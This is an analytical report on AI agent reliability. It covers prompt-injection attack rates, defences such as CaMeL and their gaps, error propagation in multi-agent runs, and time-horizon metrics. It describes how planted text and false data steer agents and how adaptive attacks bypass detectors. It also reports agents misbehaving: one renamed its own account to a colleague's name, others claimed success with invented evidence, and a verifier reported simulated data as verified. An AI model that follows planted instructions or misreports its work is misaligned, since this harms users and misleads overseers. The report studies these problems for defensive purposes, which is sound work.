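The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% without any change to the model, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, and real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to reach or try 200 times unnoticed. The figures therefore overstate everyday risk, but they show that a model's resistance is not a guarantee.

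The Fable 5.1 row includes answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a separate classifier detects possible cyber misuse. This happened for about 64% of requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging but doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifier did not divert requests at random and may have diverted the most dangerous attacks.

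Attack success rates also depend on what the agent is operating. When Fable 5.1 controlled a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts. In a browser test, none of 1,100 attempts got past the full set of safeguards, although the testers had developed those attacks against an older model. Earlier in the year, the pattern was the reverse. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, while on a graphical interface a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. So some situations are much harder to attack than others, and an average success rate does not show which ones.

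### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Training and probes make attacks less likely to succeed. Another approach limits what the model can do if it follows a planted instruction. In a simple version included in AgentDojo, the model selects the tools it will need before it reads any untrusted data. If the task is to summarise emails, it selects only the tool for reading email, so it cannot carry out a planted instruction to send one. This reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%.

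Limiting an agent to tools it chooses in advance fails as a defense when the agent can't tell beforehand which tools it will need. It also fails when the tools for the task are enough to carry out the attack, which was true of 17% of the test cases. For example, a coordinator that must book a van needs the booking tool, so an attacker who manipulates the coordinator can use that tool too.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, controls the individual values as well as the tools. It works in four steps:

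1. A planning model reads the trusted request and the tool descriptions, but no retrieved data. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. When the program needs a fact from free text, a second, *quarantined* model reads that text. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a time or a yes or no.
3. The interpreter labels every value with the sources it came from.
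4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against a policy, and refuses the call or asks the user if they don't comply.

The labels follow a simple rule from computer security research of the 1970s. Let $L(x)$ be the set of sources that influenced the value $x$. If the program computes $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

$$L(z) = L(x) \cup L(y).$$

A policy gives each sensitive argument $z$ a set $T$ of acceptable sources, and the call may go ahead only if $L(z) \subseteq T$, where $L(z)$ is the set of sources that contributed to $z$. The result of a calculation or summary keeps the labels of its inputs, so the check still applies to values derived from untrusted data.

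In the example of the ticket note with the false address, the planning model writes "district hospital" into the program before anyone opens the tickets. The quarantined model may later accept everything in the note, but it can't change the destination because the program uses it only to extract whether an engineer is coming and when. The clinic's policy could also require that the destination of any vaccine transfer come from the standing instructions. Then, even if a badly written plan took the address from the note, the address's label would show its source and the system would block the booking.

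*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which restricts what a program may access. If a sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still cause confidential data to be sent in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can block that message because of where its contents came from. The paper also criticises the choice of Python, because some of its features, such as variables that can change type, make it hard to prove before a program runs that it will keep its data separate.

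Later designs use similar tracking or move the check elsewhere. FLOWSEAL, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, uses information-flow control against leaks of private data. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a defense that monitors an agent's actions from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The paper argues that defenses based on prompts and training require few changes to an agent but can't control what happens once planted text has influenced it. Designs like CaMeL give stronger guarantees, but developers have to rebuild how the agent carries out tasks.

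### Lost tasks and remaining gaps

The separation causes some tasks to fail when the right action depends on text that nobody has read yet. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The account number comes from the file, so it counts as untrusted. A strict policy blocks the payment, and the task fails. If the policy allows the payment, anyone who can edit the file can redirect the money. The system can also ask the user to confirm the number, which works if the user knows the right one and keeps reading such requests after seeing many of them.

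This problem arises often in coordination, because organisations use an LLM for that job so that it can react to unexpected messages. A plan written at 06:00 can include a branch for "engineer delayed", but probably not one for an engineer who offers to bring a portable cooling unit.

Simpler defences also have drawbacks. In AgentDojo, several raised the number of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack, presumably because they put more emphasis on the user's original request. A detector that stopped the run whenever it flagged a possible injection lowered that number because it stopped too many harmless runs. With every defence, attacks reduced utility, the benchmark's measure of completed user tasks, by 15–20%.

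CaMeL does not protect against false data that keeps the agent within its plan. Debenedetti and colleagues described this weakness of isolation in 2024, using the example of a hotel listing whose hidden text makes the model recommend that hotel. The agent calls only permitted tools and returns a hotel, as the user asked. In the cold store, a planted note might lead the quarantined model to report that an engineer is already on the way. The program would then take its "repair under way" branch and open no ticket while the room kept warming.

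A designer can close this gap by extending the labels to decisions. If an untrusted condition $c$ determines whether the program reaches a step, the sources $L(c)$ also count as sources of that step, and the policy can forbid untrusted sources for that step. But then a ticket note could never stop the coordinator from opening another ticket, so the clinic would get a second engineer each time.

The plan is only as trustworthy as what the planning model reads. A misleading tool description reaches that model as trusted input, and so does a poisoned note if the harness loads saved memory into the model's prompt. Someone has to review each tool's description when installing the tool and again whenever the supplier changes the description. Saved notes need to keep the labels of the text they came from.

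### Planted and accidental errors

The coordinator cannot always tell a planted false value from an accidental one. The models that Yang and colleagues tested often repeated plausible wrong search results, and an attacker who controls a web page could exploit the same weakness without writing any instructions. Some defences therefore help with both kinds of error. Re-reading a record after a change catches a failed update whether a bug or sabotage caused it, and a rule that starts the backup unit when the room reaches a set temperature applies whatever misled the coordinator.

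Source labels help less with accidental errors. The label on the Fahrenheit reading would have named the clinic's own thermometer server, which the policy trusts, so the system would have accepted the wrong number. A probe that looks for planted instructions would also have missed the error, because the reading contained no instructions.

The larger difference is that attackers, unlike accidental faults, can adapt to the defence. A detector that misses 5% of faulty results will keep missing about 5% of accidental ones. An attacker who can keep trying new variants, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, needs about 20 attempts on average and can then reuse the one that worked. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* notes that adaptive attacks can bypass defences tuned to fixed templates, and Shade's results against the probes fit this pattern.

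Redundancy is also weaker against attackers. Two independent sources that each give a false answer 1% of the time are both wrong in only 0.01% of cases, but that calculation doesn't hold if one stolen password gives access to both. The residual test has the same weakness if an attacker shifts all three thermometers together. A second source protects against an attacker only if the attacker can't reach it. A coordinator that doubts a new delivery address should therefore have somebody ring the hospital on the number in the clinic's own records, not the one in the ticket.

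## Where errors enter a task and why they go uncorrected

A faulty tool, a bad sensor, a poor plan or an attacker can give a coordinator false information. The coordinator often corrects the error and the task still succeeds. Wang and colleagues traced uncorrected errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems.

Of the 95 runs, 88 come from the Who&When dataset, published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). In 29 of these, a coordinator in the Magentic-One framework directed agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In the other 59, a manager in the CaptainAgent system assembled a team of "experts" for each question. The remaining seven runs come from trajectories that Cemri and colleagues collected for MAST.

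### Tracing an error from origin to failure

The study's record of a run covers an error from start to finish. The right-hand column applies this record to the invented cold store, where a ticket search returned last week's data.

| Item | Meaning | Cold store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Earliest fault whose consequences reach the failure | The coordinator concludes from old data that an engineer is on the way |
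| Carrier | Part of the agents' state that keeps the error alive | The statement "repair under way" in the coordinator's context |
| Contradicting evidence | Anything seen before the failure that conflicts with the error | No engineer arrives and the room keeps warming |
| Response | What the agents did about it, and whether that removed the error | The coordinator reads the thermometers again but keeps the statement |
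| Consequence | The wrong or missing result | Nobody repairs the unit and the vaccine passes 8 °C |

Anthropic's Claude filled in these records, with a separate instance reading each run in full. Wang and colleagues have not measured how often human annotators would agree with Claude, but the existing human annotations in Who&When allow a partial check. They mark a *decisive step* in every run, the step whose correction would have saved the task. Claude placed the origin at that step in 40 of the 88 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. When Claude chose an earlier step, the plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the decisive step acted on it.

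The human labels are also open to doubt. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the dataset's cases and found the label uncertain in 14, often because the agents had attempted the task several times and made a separate error each time. The step labelled as the start of an error is therefore an estimate.

### Early errors and late symptoms

In the Who&When runs, the median point at which the error originated was 18% of the way through. The median distance from there to the wrong answer, or to the end of the run if there was no wrong answer, was 67% of the run. Because many runs were short, this distance was typically only 5.5 steps, but in one run it was 126.

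| Kind of origin | Runs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabricated fact, result or check | 25 | 26% |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 | 11% |
| Faulty handoff between agents | 8 | 8% |
| Faulty tool or interface | 7 | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4 | 4% |
| Problem in the outside environment | 1 | 1% |

In one of the cruder fabrications, an agent passed the placeholder text "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool as if it were a real key, and the tool reported success. The shares depend on the mix of systems, since fabrications started 39% of CaptainAgent failures but only 7% of Magentic-One failures. The study probably undercounts silent tool faults, because an annotator who has only the trajectory can't tell that a well-formed result is wrong unless something else in the run conflicts with it.

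A larger study of coding agents, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a similar delay. It examined 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks, and 1,184 of the runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, but two people reviewed every failed run and decided the final labels. Failed runs had a median of 27 steps, and the agent made its decisive error at a median of step 7. By about step 12, half of the failed runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16.

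In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without a message, so the agent continued as if it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder and received its first error message at step 23.

False premises like this one, meaning unverified assumptions about the task or environment, caused 30.7% of the decisive errors. In total, 57.9% involved available information that the agent ignored, forgot or misread. A lack of knowledge or skill explained 32.8%. This fits the large share of wrong decisions in Wang and colleagues' data, although the two studies define their categories differently. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also reports early errors. In runs of 20 to 200 steps, human annotators placed the first mistake at a median of step 14, 7 or 2.5, depending on the subset.

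Most of the models in these studies are now old, but *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and used ordinary code to score the runs. When Claude Opus 5 only had to judge whether a described action should go ahead, it was right 97.7% of the time. When it had to gather the evidence itself and then take one action, it succeeded in 60.3% of cases. The second test is stricter because a correct action counted as a failure if the agent took it before establishing the necessary facts. Across the five models tested, agents often stopped investigating too soon or acted too early, but they usually carried out a single action correctly once they had the evidence.

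### Evidence that agents left unused

In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. In 32 of those, the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), it was in an agent's input but had no effect. Agents never mentioned it in 41 of these runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in the other 19. For example, one verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

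*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) suggests that errors go uncorrected because an agent reuses an early assumption over many steps and treats later results as confirmation of it instead of as reasons to check it. In the cold store, an agent that assumed the engineer had arrived might take a reading that holds at 7.4 °C for one run as proof.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so the 88% is not the share of all contradictions that agents ignore. A run in which an agent used the evidence well would often have succeeded and been left out of the sample. An annotator who knows that a run failed can also spot contradictions more easily than an agent in the middle of it.

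Zhao and colleagues also examined 610 successful runs, which allows a comparison with failed ones. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. Signs of an error appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs and in only 37% of failed runs. Part of this gap arises because the study counts only responses made while recovery was still possible, and in failed runs the first sign often came after that point. Even so, the gap suggests that successful and failed runs differ less in whether the agent makes errors than in whether it responds to signs of them.

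### Why a new plan can repeat the failure

A problem was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). The agent that had made the error or its coordinator flagged it in 17 of these, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in three. In another 14 runs, an agent expressed only vague doubt, such as "please verify", and there was no follow-up.

Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or writing a new plan. Four responses removed part of the false state, and none removed all of it. This is also partly because the study selected failed runs. In most of the 11 runs where Claude placed the origin after the human-labelled step, the agents had repaired the labelled error and a different one caused the failure. Agents can therefore correct themselves, but the study does not count those corrections.

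Magentic-One's coordinator often detected from its progress record that the agents were stuck in a loop. Its unsuccessful responses commonly changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

This happens because the model chooses each action based on everything in its prompt, and a new plan adds text without deleting the false statement. Suppose the cold-store coordinator's prompt wrongly states that a repair is under way. Its first plan is to wait and read the thermometers again. When the room keeps warming, it makes a new plan and tells the pharmacist that an engineer is coming. When that changes nothing, it searches the tickets again and receives the same outdated copy. The three plans differ, but none includes opening a ticket. To get out of the loop, the coordinator has to check the statement against another source, for example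 by having somebody phone the repair company, and then replace the statement.

Long repair attempts can be a sign of this problem. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones took 12. After the point of no return, agents in 24% of failed runs mainly repaired the wrong problem, and these repairs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. Agents in 26% of failed runs also claimed success with invented evidence. The 26% figure for fabrications in the 95-run study measures something different, because those fabrications started the failure, whereas 84% of the invented successes began at or after the point of no return.

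### The run with two Alex Turners

None of the 95 runs damaged a system outside its sandbox, so they provide no evidence of what an uncorrected error does to shared systems. To study this, Wang and colleagues analysed a separate run in which an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". The run came from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company.

An agent using Amazon's Nova Pro model had to find out from its colleague Alex Turner where some code was, then copy it and start a server. The released trajectory shows that the agent opened the user administration page with its second browser action and, seven actions later, had given its own account Alex's name. *TheAgentCompany* instead describes the agent as renaming another user.

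The agent then guessed two web addresses and ran two searches, without success. It opened a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, greeted him as Alex and asked for the address. After that, it replied to each of 81 prompts to continue by saying only that it was waiting for Alex Turner. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied.

The agent's input contained the evidence it needed. The user list showed two people called Alex Turner, and the conversation header showed that the message had gone to someone else. The harness did not compare the recipient with the person named in the task. A limit on identical waiting turns would have ended the run much sooner, and a rule against changing the user directory would have prevented the renaming.

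### Which controls would have reached the errors

For each of the 95 runs, Claude also judged which controls would have detected the error and could have acted on it. It could name several but had to mark one as the most direct. One control is *provenance*, a record of which observation or source a stored claim came from.

| Control | Runs reached | Most direct control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 | 11 |
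| Task contract that fixes the goal and limits at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Provenance for stored facts | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Tests with known correct results | 20 | 8 |
| Saved checkpoint | 1 | 0 |

Nobody re-ran the tasks with these controls in place, so the numbers are upper estimates of what each control could achieve. The judge's figure follows largely from its definition, since 68 of the runs contained contradicting evidence for a judge to find. A real judge might read the evidence and still approve the answer, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with most of the wrong items in the BOBA tests. The case for provenance is more concrete, because a harness could block many fabrications with a simple rule that rejects any stored fact without a source.

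Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error's origin would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to the agents' shared state. A checkpoint also cannot detect errors, which probably explains why Claude listed it as a control in just one run.

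In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested repairs on 536 failed runs from three multi-agent frameworks, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They first restored each run to the step where human annotators had located the failure, then let the agents continue without correction. The same failure recurred in 80.8% of attempts.

| Repair | Failed runs repaired |
| --- | --- |
| Up to three complete reruns | 6.9% |
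| Up to three reruns after the agents reflected on the failed answer | 4.3% |
| Up to three reruns with advice from a critic | 3.7% |
| One restart from a random step | 3.7% |
| One restart from a suspicious step, with an instruction about the symptom | 20.2% |

The last method helped most, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing a better step and how much from the instruction. Some reruns also succeeded by luck. One returned the accepted figure for how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve even though, according to its output, the data were missing and it had relied on general weather patterns. Rerunning 54 originally successful runs three times each produced 85 failures in 162 attempts. Ma and colleagues had more success by editing the plan or a message and replaying the run from there, which rescued 18% to 28% of failed Magentic-One attempts.

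### Answers that no agent produced

Wang and colleagues repeatedly found the same failure in Magentic-One runs. When the coordinator asked its model to assess progress, the model provider's content filter rejected the request and the coordinator crashed. The harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced.

A text search of the whole dataset, which didn't depend on Claude's annotations, found the crash in 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. In 25 of the 26, the harness printed an answer. The dataset's human labelers attributed 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator, most often the one that browses the web. A developer who followed the labels might spend weeks improving the browsing agent while the filter kept ending runs. The crash was not always the only problem. In eight of the 95 runs, the researchers recorded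 both a harness fault and a separate, earlier error.

The 45% is specific to this set-up. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, a content filter ended only one of 71 failed runs, while 64 ended with the agent claiming that it had finished. But other harnesses also record missing answers as if they were decisions. In the supply-chain simulation *MANGO Arena* (2026), the software treated a failed model call as an order for zero goods and logged it as a rule violation by the agent. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed. After the researchers changed the settings, seven still failed because the model used all 12,000 of its allowed tokens on hidden reasoning and wrote no answer.

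Researchers often remove such runs before they study failures. In its analysis of agent failures, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) leaves out the roughly 27% of trials that ended in infrastructure errors, such as crashed sandboxes and interrupted connections to the provider. Zhao and colleagues also excluded runs that ended abnormally. This is reasonable for studying how models behave, but the resulting failure shares are a poor guide to how often a complete system breaks down.

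## How reliability falls as tasks get longer

An agent that makes an error early often never corrects it, and a longer run also gives it more chances to make one. The simplest estimate treats every step as a separate risk. If each step independently goes wrong with probability $p$, a run of $n$ steps contains no errors with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ = 1% and $n$ = 100, the probability of a run with no errors is 36.6%, so nearly two runs in three contain an error even though 99% of the steps are correct.

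Repairing errors makes runs much more reliable. If the agent repairs 80% of its errors before they do harm, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and the share of runs without a lasting error rises to about 82%.

| Steps | Average number of errors | Runs with no error | Runs with no lasting error after 80% repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 90.4% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 36.6% | 81.9% |
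| 300 | 3 | 4.9% | 54.8% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% | 36.8% |

However, an average repair rate can hide a weakness. Suppose nine in ten errors are loud, and the agent repairs 90% of those but none of the silent ones. Its overall repair rate is 81%. If 1% of steps contain an error, silent errors spoil 0.1% of steps. Even if the agent repaired every loud error, no more than about 90% of 100-step runs could succeed.

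Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to calculate how long a task can be before success falls to a chosen rate $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With 99% accuracy per step, the success rate falls to 50% after 69 steps, while with 99.9% it takes 693 steps. This improvement of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. For this reason, the team argues that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

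### Where independence fails

Real errors tend to cluster, which can make the formula too pessimistic. If half of all runs are easy and never go wrong, while the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average rate is still 1%. But about 57% of 100-step runs are then free of errors, compared with the 36.6% the formula predicts.

An estimate that assumes a constant error rate is too optimistic when the rate rises during a run. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of web agents that succeeded in 40–50% of short tasks but in fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history of interactions. The information the agents needed was still in the context, but they mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops.

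The same caution applies to systems with several components. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) advises against multiplying the reliabilities of agents unless there is evidence that they fail independently. Two agents that read the same outdated stock database will probably make the same mistake, even if neither passes errors to the other.

### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to find out why accuracy falls during a run, even when no planning or outside knowledge is required. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

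The team tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without extended reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had given at least one wrong total in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69.

The researchers also scored each addition separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure also fell over time, so the models were making new mistakes as well as carrying old ones forward.

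Accuracy might fall over a long task because a longer prompt is harder to use, or because the model imitates the mistakes in its own earlier answers. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, which is an effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more wrong answers, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

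Larger models were more accurate on long tasks, but their own earlier mistakes still reduced their accuracy. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but got worse as the share of wrong answers in that history rose. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue text in the way it began, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

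Self-conditioning increases the number of errors in runs that already contain one, but it does not change the chance of an error-free run because it starts only after the first error. Suppose the error rate is 1% per step until the first mistake and 5% afterwards. Over 100 steps, 36.6% of runs are error-free, the same as with a constant 1% rate, but the average number of errors per run rises from 1 to about 2.5. An agent that misses its first error therefore has more to repair later.

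### Reasoning models and other remedies

Qwen3 models with extended reasoning did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning rewards models for completing the task rather than for producing a likely continuation, and because the models do not see their reasoning from earlier turns. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

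Reasoning also allowed models to do much more in one turn. Without writing out intermediate steps, none of the models tested could reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, and with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. These models are all from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

Other remedies had mixed results. Telling models to check their earlier total before each addition helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled their context windows and accuracy then collapsed. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt worked well, but only because this task needs nothing from earlier turns except the latest total. A coordinator limited in this way might book a second van because the first booking was no longer in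 its prompt.

It is unclear how far the result for reasoning models carries over to coordination. In that test, the dictionary stays in the prompt, so a model can ignore its earlier answers and still find every number. But a coordinator often has to rely on a statement it recorded earlier, such as "repair under way", that it can't recalculate.

There is some evidence of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. The team read annotations of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimated that something like it occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are rough, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it lacks a fact it needs.

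### A bound on total error

If each error makes later ones more likely, total error might grow faster and faster as a task gets longer. In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (February 2026), Fan, Tan and colleagues derived conditions under which the growth stays close to linear.

They give each response a distortion $\Delta_t$ between 0 and 1. Part of this score measures missing or wrong facts, and the rest measures how far the response's meaning is from that of the correct facts. The total after $T$ tool calls is

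$$D(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t.$$

Since no step can add more than 1, the total can't grow faster than linearly. The harder problem is how far one run can stray from the average. The proof follows the best prediction of the final total, updated after each call. This prediction is a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. If no single response can move the prediction by more than a fixed amount $c$, a standard result called Azuma's inequality gives

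$$\Pr\left[D(T) - \mathbb{E}\,D(T) \ge c\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\eta)}\right] \le \eta.$$

Typical deviations from the average therefore grow at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so making a run four times as long at most roughly doubles them.

The fixed limit $c$ depends on an assumption that the influence of each response fades. A response may affect up to $B$ later queries directly, and its effect shrinks by a factor $\beta$ at each step, with $\beta B < 1$. If $\alpha \le 1$ is the initial strength of the effect, then

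$$c = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta B}.$$

This assumption is doubtful for coordinators. A wrong booking number from step 5 does as much damage when the coordinator uses it at step 60. In the run with two Alex Turners, the mistaken belief did not fade over 81 turns.

The bound is also loose for short runs. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.7$ and $B = 1$, it allows a deviation of about 34 after ten calls at 95% confidence, although the total distortion can't exceed 10. If the average distortion is 0.5 per call, the allowed deviation exceeds the expected total until about 450 calls.

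Fan and colleagues tested three small models, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with tools that always returned the same stored answers. Total distortion grew by about 0.5 per call in chains of 10 to 60 calls. After ten calls it averaged 5.26 for Qwen2 and 4.92 for Llama 3, below the limits of 9.15 and 8.90 that the team calibrated from its data. The correlation between steps faded at the assumed rate, but this is weak evidence for that rate because the researchers had set the probability that a query depended on earlier ones to 0.7. They recommend checking against an authoritative source about every nine calls, since $0.7^9$ is about 4%, but this interval would be too long for a system where errors persist.

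Total error can grow linearly with task length while the share of error-free runs falls exponentially. With a 1% error rate per step, the average number of errors rises from 1 to 5 between 100 and 500 steps, while the share of error-free runs drops from 36.6% to 0.7%. A research summary with five small errors may still be useful. For a coordinator that moves medicine or money, a single error can cause a failure, so the share of error-free runs matters more.

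### Repeated attempts and pass^k

The cold-store coordinator starts 96 runs a day. Even if each run independently has a 99% chance of success, only 38% of days will have no failed runs. An average success rate from one attempt at each test task gives little information about how consistently a system succeeds over many runs.

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced *pass^k*, the chance that $k$ attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. *pass@k*, by contrast, is the chance that at least one of them succeeds. It suits programming tasks, where tests can identify a good attempt, but not a coordinator that dispatches vans, which can't send three and keep only the best booking.

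To estimate pass^k, researchers run each of $M$ tasks $n$ times, with $n \ge k$. If task $i$ succeeds $c_i$ times, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If four of five attempts at a task succeed, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 60%.

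Pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, must be computed for each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds at one task and succeeds half the time at another. Its average success rate is 75%. Its chance of four successes in a row is 1 for the first task and $0.5^4 = 0.0625$ for the second, so pass^4 is about 53%. Raising the average success rate to the fourth power would wrongly give 32%. Pass@4, the chance of at least one success in four attempts, is about 97% for the same two tasks.

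*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks. Its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding at a task in all eight of eight attempts, was 25%. If every task had been equally difficult, pass^8 would have been 2%.

### Consistency in 2026

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Over that period, accuracy rose much more than reliability, a combined score for consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failure. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

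Newer models did not improve equally on every part of the score. They were better at estimating how likely they were to have succeeded, and they broke fewer rules, which the team reported separately. But they still often failed at tasks they had solved in another attempt. They tended to choose similar kinds of action across attempts, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

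That last result needs careful interpretation, because the team's measure of consistent outcomes scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. For a task with success rate $\hat p$, the score is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If an agent improves from no successes in five attempts to three, its score drops from 1 to 0.04, even though it has become more useful. Agents may therefore be able to do more tasks reliably than before, even if progress on this measure is slow.

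Khanal and colleagues tested the effect of task length directly by running ten open-weight models three times on each of 396 tasks, with partial credit for completed subtasks. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person at most five minutes to 0.44 on tasks that take two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. So a task that takes a person longer isn't always much harder for an agent, which may need only a few calls to process a long document. Adding a memory of earlier steps did not improve any model's score on long tasks and lowered some.

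### How long a task current models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. It fits a curve to each model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. The 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. This horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent runs, since an agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person.

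These horizons have risen quickly. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. By March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added much longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

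Horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR estimates of about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80% for the best public models in early 2026. The 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon for GPT-5 and 8 times as long for the later models. It would be only 3.1 times as long if every minute of work carried the same risk of failure. The larger gap suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty.

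METR's own data in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* support this. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it solved the rest half the time, its pass^4 would be about 35%, compared with 6% ($0.5^4$) if it had a 50% chance of solving every task. An operator who knows which tasks the agent always solves can rely on it for those.

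METR found very similar trends in agents' 50% and 80% time horizons, the lengths of task they complete with those success rates, so agents now do much longer tasks with 80% success than they did a year ago. But an 80% horizon combines many tasks and doesn't show whether an agent repeats its successes. The best evidence on repeatability is from Rabanser and colleagues, who found that consistency lagged behind accuracy. Their study predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it can't show whether consistency has caught up in the newest models.

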